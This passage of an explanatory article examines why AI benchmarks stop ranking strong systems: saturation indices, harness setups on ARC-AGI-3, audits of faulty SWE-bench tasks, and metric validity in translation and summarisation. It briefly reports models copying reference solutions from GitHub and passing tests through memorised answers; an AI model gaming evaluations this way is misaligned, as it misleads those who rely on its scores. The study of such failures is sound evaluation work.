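The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling instead of estimating the ceiling separately. The best model is therefore treated as being at the ceiling of every benchmark. If five models scored between 30% and 32% on a 500-item test, the index would be 0.98, or very high saturation, even though two-thirds of the test was still unsolved.

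Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates of ceilings are rarely available, so someone has to inspect the unsolved items to tell which case applies. If skilled people can solve them and the grader accepts their answers, the test can still measure improvement. If the items are faulty, as OpenAI found with many frequently failed tasks in the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the leaders may already be at a noise ceiling.

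### What the index found in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and in widely cited research papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and reasonably current results, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Of the 29 benchmarks that scored 0.7 or more on the index, 14 scored 0.9 or more.

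These counts depend heavily on the default setting. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from α = 0.5 to the ordinary sample size, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same group. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring group, and the benchmarks' order from most to least saturated changed little (rank correlation 0.92). When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same group. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated. Using the ordinary sample size can only lower a benchmark's index, so fewer than 29 would probably reach 0.7 under that setting.

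Akhtar and colleagues found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, and benchmark size was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the factors together. Part of this result comes from how the index is calculated. In the table above, the default index falls from 0.97 to 0.70 as the test grows from 100 items to 10,000, even though the models' scores stay the same. Making benchmarks larger is still sound advice, because a longer test of the same difficulty separates close systems better.

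Benchmark age was the other consistent predictor. The index averaged 0.51 for benchmarks released in the previous two years, 0.52 for those two to five years old, and 0.60 for older ones. This raw trend was not statistically significant, and age became a clear predictor only in the joint analysis. Old tests plausibly saturate because models improve while the items stay the same, but the simple comparison by age is weak evidence for this.

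Akhtar and colleagues also found no significant difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose makers keep the items secret, and they advise against relying on secrecy to prevent saturation. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether secrecy delays saturation. If private benchmarks became saturated as often as the whole sample did, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so even the best possible result for private benchmarks would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Secrecy is also meant to stop models from memorising the answers, and a saturation index does not measure how well it does that.

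The comparison between formats had more evenly sized groups, with 28 benchmarks that use closed questions, such as multiple choice, and 31 that ask for open-ended answers. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference here either. But with groups of this size, the shares of saturated benchmarks would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either format.

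Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. By 20 November 2026, however, ten models had the same score of 98.5% on the first version, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that the organisation behind the series keeps up to date. An index calculated from five of those scores would be 1 whatever the setting.

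### When the setup decides the order

These calculations all deal with chance and assume that the systems took the test the same way, but published scores often don't meet that condition. Akhtar and colleagues had to choose among leaderboards that used different testing procedures and scoring criteria for the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the ARC series, shows how much the procedure can matter.

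The test consists of simple games with no instructions. Players must work out the rules and goal by trying things, and their score depends partly on how few actions they need compared with people. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored 0.26%. Nearly all the models were at the test's floor, so it could not rank them.

Every model needs software called a *harness* to play, which passes it the state of the game, returns its moves, and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long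 conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for one model under both setups, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
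| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the model scored 36 points higher on the adapted setup than on the standard one. Its scores at different effort levels were up to 45 points apart on the standard setup, but on the adapted setup they all fell within 3.2 points of one another, near the ceiling. Although the model and games were the same, the adapted setup was nearly saturated and left much less room to measure differences between effort levels.

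By November, the choice of setup also determined which model came first. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the setup. That score almost certainly comes from the adapted setup, because it is far above the model's standard score.

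| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The order changed because the adapted setup helped some models more than others. It added about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 for Fable 5.2 and 48 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Chance could still explain some of the differences between models. If each game were independent and simply won or lost, a gap such as 81.2% versus 70.3% would need nearly 120 games per model to reach 1.96 standard errors. This is only a rough guide, because ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit and its games have several linked levels. Comparing the models game by game would be more precise. The effect of the setup is much harder to attribute to chance, because a few dozen games would be enough to confirm a 30-point change in a single model's score.

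Mixing setups can also exaggerate progress over time. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and its successor, GPT-6, at 99.95%. The Decoder, a technology news site, makes clear that GPT-5.6's figure is a standard score, whereas GPT-6's matches its adapted score. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but more than a third short of the maximum.

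OpenAI had objected to the standard setup before GPT-6 came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own harness, which retains the model's reasoning and condenses old context. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without each developer's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

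Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the score. A company that will run the model through the developer's own software, with its memory features on, should give more weight to the adapted score. The standard score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how well different models perform with the same minimal help. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

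A harness built for particular tasks deserves more suspicion than one that only preserves a model's memory. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score depended largely on what the harness's builders already knew about that environment.

An evaluator who wants to rank the leading systems should choose a setup that resembles the intended use before looking at the scores, then run every system under it. If two reasonable setups rank the systems differently, the evaluator should publish both results, because adding test items would make each ranking more precise but would not make the two agree.

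## Finding faulty questions and graders that cap the score

Mistakes in a test can stop it from measuring differences between good systems, even when every system takes it under the same sensible setup. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. A limit like this, caused by faulty questions or graders rather than by the difficulty of the task, is a *noise ceiling*. Good systems bunch together below it much as they would below 100%, so someone looking only at the scores could conclude that they all struggled with the same hard problems.

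The simplest cause is a wrong answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. The question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the listed answer is 2. Land and Bikel found that such errors in GSM8K, another set of school problems, had passed unchanged into benchmarks built from it.

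A grader can reject correct work even when the key is correct, for instance by marking "one" wrong because the key has "1". A task can also leave out a requirement that the grader enforces. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven database questions that a system can pass only by removing quotation marks, a step the questions don't mention. Some questions have no single right answer, such as whether a baby is wearing socks in a photograph where nobody could tell.

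Other faults inflate scores. A weak grader accepts incomplete work, and instructions that give away the solution make a task too easy. These faults don't lower the maximum achievable score, but they can still cause systems to be ranked in the wrong order.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from an issue, usually a bug report, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others check that everything else still works. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different but correct fix can fail.

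In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported scores on it when they released models. In the six months to February 2026, however, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

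The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that were not in the description, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three separate issues, only one of which is in the description.

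By these percentages, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. If the other 418 were sound, a system that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Models could get past this ceiling if they had been trained on the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The company concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training,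 so it stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer and come with extra requirements written by people. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) broken. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

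The faulty tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, or tests too weak to catch incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space when its hidden test required two.

The best system scored 80.3%, but the noise ceiling would be about 70% if no system could pass a broken task, so that system must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is partly because weak tests make a task easier. Weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often on 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents on 4.1%. Without those tasks, the ceiling would be about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'.

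Models could also look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the test, reports that a leading model copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of them. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with another test, DeepSWE, in June because of copying. According to The Decoder, the switch raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. But in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, *TestJack* (2026) found a requirement that the prompt doesn't state and that most of the passing models ignored, so it is unclear whether their solutions are complete.

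Estimates of how much of SWE-bench Pro is faulty depend on the definition. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the hidden tests. The judges flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro and 23% of SWE-bench Verified. On tasks whose status was already known, they caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%:

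| Main fault | Tasks | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment decides the result | 247 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Too low |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Too high |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Too high |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Other | 21 | Mixed |

The 66% includes every task in which they changed one of the task's own files, even if the change only made the tests run more efficiently. It therefore probably overstates the share of tasks that gave wrong grades.

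### How faulty items can reverse a ranking

Suppose 30% of a test's items are faulty. System A solves nearly all the sound items and none of the faulty ones. System B is weaker but passes some of the faulty items, perhaps because its training data included the original solutions.

| | Share of the test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 70% | 99% | 96% |
| Faulty items | 30% | 0% | 20% |
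| Total score | 100% | 69.3% | 73.2% |

System B ranks first by 3.9 points, although it fails four times as many sound items. Any pass rate above 7% on the faulty items would have put it first. A rate of 20% is realistic, because Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

Adding more items of the same quality would make the wrong order look more certain. With 731 items, System B's lead is about 1.6 standard errors, and with about 1,030 it would reach the usual threshold of 1.96. Removing the faulty items corrects the order, and System A leads by three points, or 3.1 standard errors, on the remaining 512.

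### Questions with no single right answer

The author of an underspecified task can usually repair it by adding the missing detail. But no added detail will settle which of two good poems is better. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses this difference in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If X is the prompt and Y is the reference answer, the *reliability ceiling* is

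R* = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the prompt fully determines the answer, R* is 1. Majumdar proves that no model's output can carry more than a fraction R* of the information in the reference answer, because the model sees only the prompt. More context would remove part of the shortfall, but the rest is subjective and would remain whatever the model was told.

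But R* can differ from the highest score a system can expect. Suppose there are 16 equally common answers, each prompt narrows them down to two equally good ones, and the key lists one of the two at random. The uncertainty falls from four bits to one, so R* is 75%, but no system can expect to match the key more than half the time.

Majumdar also proves that under this kind of random key, models' scores on two independent runs cannot correlate perfectly. The proof doesn't show how far the correlation falls below 1, and on a long test the gap could be tiny.

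The evidence that real tests have such ceilings is much thinner than the theory. It comes from one comparison of published scores, which combines Akhtar and colleagues' data on code, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks with results from seven writing benchmarks. On most of the writing benchmarks, the leading models scored close together but well below the maximum, whereas top scores on the saturated mathematics benchmarks were near-perfect. Subjective questions would produce this pattern, but so would inconsistent graders or a weakness shared by current models. The comparison doesn't measure how ambiguous any benchmark is, so it can't show where a particular test's ceiling lies.

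An evaluator can get more direct evidence by asking several experts to answer the same questions independently. If they still disagree about a question after discussing their reasons, it needs several accepted answers or should be removed. Vendrow and colleagues listed all the valid answers they could find for reading-comprehension questions and removed those too open-ended for a complete list.

### How to audit a test

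An audit should start with the items that strong systems fail. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. Simple methods of finding suspicious items can work well. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled, and their fitted curves found only slightly more. The failures should come from several developers' systems, because an audit of one system's failures will mostly correct the faults that hurt that system.

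Reviewers also need to sample the items that strong systems pass, or they will miss weak graders and leaked solutions. Dan and colleagues found that the tests for one SWE-bench Pro task could pass a new cache even if it stored nothing and every read from it failed. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from its top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

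Experts should then solve the doubtful items without seeing the official answer, since a task can look clear to someone who already knows what its author wanted. Dan and colleagues gave each task with corrected instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original version nor the reference solution, and kept the correction only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Each item needs more than one expert, because experts make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues found that an expert in an earlier clean-up of MMLU had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

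The results give an estimate of the ceiling. Suppose a test has 500 items, and reviewers read all 100 that at least one strong system failed. They find 60 on which the grader rejects correct work. They also sample 100 of the other 400 items and find four more, which suggests about 16 among the 400. That makes an estimated 76 faulty items and a ceiling of 84.8%. The 95% interval for the fault rate among the 400 items is 1.6% to 9.8%, which puts the ceiling between about 80% and 87%. Items with overly lenient graders belong in a separate count because they don't lower the ceiling.

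This interval accounts only for sampling error. If reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault, the evaluator should calculate the ceiling under each definition. An audit that skips the sample can also miss faults. OpenAI's reviewers examined the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so their estimate would not include any faults that the filter missed in the other 445.

The last step is to re-score every system on the sound and repaired items and publish the result beside the original score. Repairing a hard item is better than deleting it, because hard items help separate strong systems, but a repair can make the grader too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests on flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed solutions then passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that had seemed sound, 29% of failed solutions passed,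 so some of the 61% are probably wrong too. Accepting them all would raise the top 30 submissions' scores by 6.6 to 12 points, a wide enough spread to change their order.

### What cleaning did to scores and rankings

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks that many researchers considered saturated. They inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong, then corrected wrong answer keys and removed bad questions. In GSM8K they removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected one answer, which cut the average model's errors from 10.1 to 5.2. In 8 of the 14 benchmarks with comparable results, faulty items caused more than half of the apparent errors. But they caused only 10% of the errors on a set of questions about what pronouns refer to, so most errors there were real mistakes.

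Cleaning made these tests better at showing how often models fail, but the questions were still too easy to rank the best models. On the 274 remaining GSM8K questions, the 24 model versions made between 1 and 19 errors, and 11 of them made three or fewer. The cleaned sets may also still contain faulty questions on which every model's answer happened to match the answer key.

Correcting faulty items can change a ranking a lot when systems differ in how they handle those items. Jin and colleagues studied tests in which a system turns a question into a database query. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from one benchmark, BIRD, and in 76 of 121 from another, Spider 2.0-Snow. They then corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and reran 16 systems. CHESS, previously seventh, rose from 62% to 81% and tied for first. The former leader fell to seventh and the former runner-up to eleventh.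 Some systems had benefited from the errors, including one that earned credit on two examples by making the same mistake as the people who wrote the answer key.

The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32. With 16 systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, and with only 100 examples, the exact new positions are uncertain too. But the ranking on the uncorrected examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full benchmark, so the choice of examples is unlikely to explain most of the change.

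In other cases the ranking hardly changed. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) accepted corrected labels for 598 difficult images, the best model's accuracy rose by 10.5 points, but only about 5% of model pairs swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.90). *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and removing badly written questions moved models by at most two places. A small overall change can still matter to a buyer if it affects the top of the ranking.

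In tests by Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-bench Pro, so faulty tasks now barely cap the score. Opus 5 leads the fifth-placed system, which scored 95.6%, by 4.4 standard errors, but it leads Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 99.1%, by only about 0.6. The audit may also have favoured Opus 5 slightly, because Dan and colleagues used the failures of two models, including Opus 5, to find faulty tasks.

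## Comparing the test with a trusted measure among strong systems only

A test with a sound answer key and plenty of items can still rank good systems by something other than the quality its users care about. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the test's scores with a more trustworthy measure, such as expert ratings or results in actual use. Testing specialists call this measure a *criterion*. For a programming test, the criterion might be how often software maintainers accept a system's work.

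Evaluators usually summarize such a comparison with the Pearson correlation, *r*. It is 1 if the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. They usually calculate *r* over all their systems, and a few very bad ones can be enough to make it high. A high correlation therefore does not necessarily justify using the cheap test in place of the expensive criterion.

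Suppose a test gives 20 good systems scores that are unrelated to their human ratings. If the evaluator adds two systems that are ten standard deviations below the rest on both measures, the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.90. The test separates the two terrible systems from the rest but cannot rank the other 20.

### Two bad translation systems

Some of the best evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have long compared human ratings of systems with scores from automatic metrics, which are programs that grade translations. BLEU, introduced in 2002 and long the standard metric, measures how many of the short word sequences in a system's translation also occur in a human translation of the same text, and penalises translations that are too short. A correct translation that uses different words can therefore score badly. Newer metrics, such as YiSi-1 and YiSi-2, use neural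 networks to compare meanings. YiSi-1 compares the system's output with a human translation, while YiSi-2 compares it with the original text.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition for translation metrics. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) covers a round with 233 translation systems and 18 language pairs. People rated individual translations on a scale up to 100. The organisers adjusted for how strict each rater was and averaged the ratings for each system.

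Across all the systems in a language pair, metrics that use a human translation generally correlated above 0.8 with these ratings. But when the organisers narrowed the comparison step by step to the best four systems, the correlation fell towards zero or below in 7 of the 18 language pairs.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the same data. People rated two of the 22 English–German systems far below the others. YiSi-2's correlation with the ratings was 0.92 over all 22 systems and −0.01 without those two. BLEU's fell from 0.97 to 0.81. YiSi-2's scores had no relation to the order of the other 20 systems, even though its correlation over all 22 was nearly as high as BLEU's. These BLEU figures come from a standardised version of the program. The correlation for another version fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.42.

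Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. On Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one bad system too high, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Outliers hardly mattered in some language pairs, such as Lithuanian–English, where removing them raised BLEU's correlation from 0.96 to 0.97.

### How often a metric leads to the wrong choice

Mathur and colleagues examined how often a metric would favour the wrong one of two systems, which a correlation doesn't measure. For each of 1,362 pairs of systems, they used significance tests to decide whether the metric showed a difference and whether the human ratings did. The table gives the results for BLEU, which is scored from 0 to 100.

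| BLEU result for the pair | Human ratings of the same pairs |
|---|---|
| No significant difference | One system is significantly better in about half |
| Significant difference of up to 3 points | No significant difference in more than half |
| Significant difference of 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter |

Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two BLEU points. Gains of that size matched a real improvement in the human ratings only about half the time. A developer could require a larger gain before accepting a new system, but would then reject more systems that people consider better.

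YiSi-1 and two other metrics made fewer errors than BLEU. Metrics tend to make the same errors, which limits the benefit of checking several. More than half of the errors made by any one of five metrics were also made by the other four.

These error rates depend on treating the human ratings as correct. Some of BLEU's apparent false alarms may have been real differences too small for the ratings to detect.

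### Whether high quality is to blame

Metrics might agree less with people about the top systems because the metrics work worse on high-quality output. For example, two excellent translations may differ in tone or nuance, which a metric that counts shared words won't detect. Or the top systems may be so close in quality that they would be hard to order with any measure. In that case, a metric should do equally badly on a group of closely matched poor systems.

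Research on automatic summaries at first seemed to support the idea that high quality was the problem. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, found that metrics that behave similarly on summaries with average scores disagree strongly about high-scoring ones. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, pointed out that this analysis compared the full range of summaries with a narrow slice at the top, so the two sets differed in the width of their scoring range as well as in quality. They divided the range into equal thirds instead.

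The next table shows the result for the metrics ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. The figures are values of Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures put every pair in the same order and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

| Source of the summaries | Full range | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
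| TAC, from 2008 and 2009 competitions | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| CNN/DailyMail news articles | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The metrics agreed poorly in every third. Six metrics make 15 pairs, and on the TAC summaries all 15 agreed more in the top third than in the lowest. On the news summaries, 7 of the 15 did. This is strong evidence that a narrow range is enough to cause disagreement. High quality may also contribute, because on the news summaries 12 of the 15 pairs agreed less in the top third than in the middle.

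These summarisation studies compared metrics with one another, which is a poor substitute for comparing them with people, because metrics can agree with each other and still be wrong. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) made both comparisons on nine datasets in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*. On average, two automatic metrics ranked about 20% of system pairs in opposite orders, while an automatic metric and a human rating did so for about 35%.

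Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations with human ratings over a moving window of four or eight translation systems, from the worst to the best, so that every correlation covered the same number of systems. The correlations did not consistently decline as quality rose. In four language pairs, the best systems were close to human quality. As the comparison narrowed to the top systems, agreement with human ratings fell in two of these pairs, stayed the same in one and rose in the other.

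The results for windows of four systems were very unstable. For German–English, the correlation between BLEU and human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two windows share three systems. If scores and ratings are unrelated and normally distributed, four systems are equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1. The finding about 7 of 18 language pairs rests on windows of four, so it is weak evidence that metrics fail on good translations in particular.

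Results for summaries are mixed too. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020), people judged summaries of 100 news articles written by 25 systems. Some of these systems copy sentences from the article and others write new ones. When both kinds were compared together, metrics agreed less with people as the comparison narrowed to the best systems. Among the systems that write new sentences, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with people's judgments as the comparison narrowed. Among those that copy, several metrics agreed more with people on the best few systems. The study did not test these changes for significance because there were so few systems.

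### Telling a narrow range from a real loss of validity

Statisticians call the effect of a narrow sample *restriction of range*. A correlation falls when the systems are more alike, even if the test is just as accurate for them as for the rest. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

narrow r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here *r* is the correlation over all systems, and *u* is the standard deviation of the criterion in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation over all systems. A correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.72 when *u* is 0.5 and to 0.46 when *u* is 0.25. It falls because the differences between systems are smaller while the test's errors are as large as before.

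By this formula, restriction of range would produce BLEU's English–German fall from 0.97 to 0.81 if removing the two bad systems cut the spread of human ratings to about 35% of its original size. The last column shows the formula's results for other metrics, using the same 35%. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the human version, chrF compares sequences of characters, and ESIM is a trained neural network.

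| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Expected from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 |

A spread of 35% explains, to within 0.03, the drops in correlation of all five metrics that use a human translation, so these metrics were probably about as accurate for the better systems as for the whole group. With the same spread, YiSi-2 should have kept a correlation of about 0.63, but its correlation was −0.01. With 20 systems, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.45 to 0.43, which excludes 0.63. YiSi-2's high correlation over all 22 systems came from recognising bad translations, and it had little or no validity for the rest. The 35% was fitted to BLEU's results, so an evaluator with the original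 ratings should measure the spread directly.

An evaluator who has the original data can also plot test scores against the criterion and fit a line. If the line is equally steep for strong and weaker systems, and both groups scatter around it equally, restriction of range is the likely explanation. If the strong systems scatter more widely, or the line flattens among them, as it does when the test has a ceiling, the test is losing validity there.

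A buyer who has to choose among the strong systems gets an unreliable ranking whether the scatter comes from chance or from something systematic, such as a metric that scores literal translations too high. A longer test will reduce only the scatter that comes from chance.

### Small gaps between systems

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that new summarisation systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. To test comparisons this close, they measured how well ROUGE-1 agreed with human judgements on pairs of systems no more than 0.5 points apart. Kendall's tau was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.0 on another, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.08 means that the metric orders about 54%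 of pairs correctly.

BERTScore did better but showed the same pattern. On the first dataset, its tau was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. This means it ordered about 89% of all pairs correctly, and about 71% of the closest ones.

The human judgements may be partly responsible, because people had judged only 100 summaries from each system. When Deutsch and colleagues drew different random sets of documents from those 100, the resulting human rankings agreed with one another at a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. Most of that disagreement must be about systems of similar quality. If the human rankings of such systems are almost random, even a perfect metric will seem to fail on them. Deutsch and colleagues therefore call their figures best estimates and recommend collecting more judgements on pairs of similar systems.

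### Whether model-based judges do better

Evaluators now often score text with far more capable models, either neural networks trained to predict human ratings or general language models prompted to grade an answer. Both usually agree with people better than word-matching metrics do. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), the trained metrics MetricX and COMET matched human judgements substantially better than BLEU, which was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto.

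*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a 2025 review by Oliva, Correia and colleagues, reports that word-matching metrics identify poor systems better than they separate medium from high quality. It finds that language-model judges agree with people more closely, but that agreement is still only low to moderate and varies a lot between methods. The studies it cites on how agreement changes with system quality tested older metrics. Better overall agreement therefore doesn't establish that a judge can rank the best systems, as YiSi-2's results show.

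Judges' biases are a reason to be cautious about their verdicts in close comparisons. Oliva and colleagues list several, including a preference for longer answers and for text that resembles the judge's own. Even a small bias can reverse the order of two close systems.

Developers can also make a metric less trustworthy by optimising for it. Some translation systems produce several candidate translations and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and said that a ranking based on human evaluation would replace it.

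An evaluator can still use a judge to reduce the amount of human work. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose having people rate a small random sample of texts while the automatic metric scores all of them. They estimate one system's lead over another as

lead = human lead on rated texts + λ × (metric lead on unrated texts − metric lead on rated texts)

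The weight λ depends on how closely the metric follows the human ratings. Suppose people rate 200 texts and put system A ahead by 1.0 point. A's lead on the metric is 3.0 points on those 200 texts but only 2.0 on several thousand others, which suggests that the sample happened to suit A. With λ = 0.5, we subtract half of that 1.0-point difference from the human result, so the estimated lead falls to 0.5 points. If the metric always overrates A by the same amount, the error cancels out because it affects both sets of texts equally.

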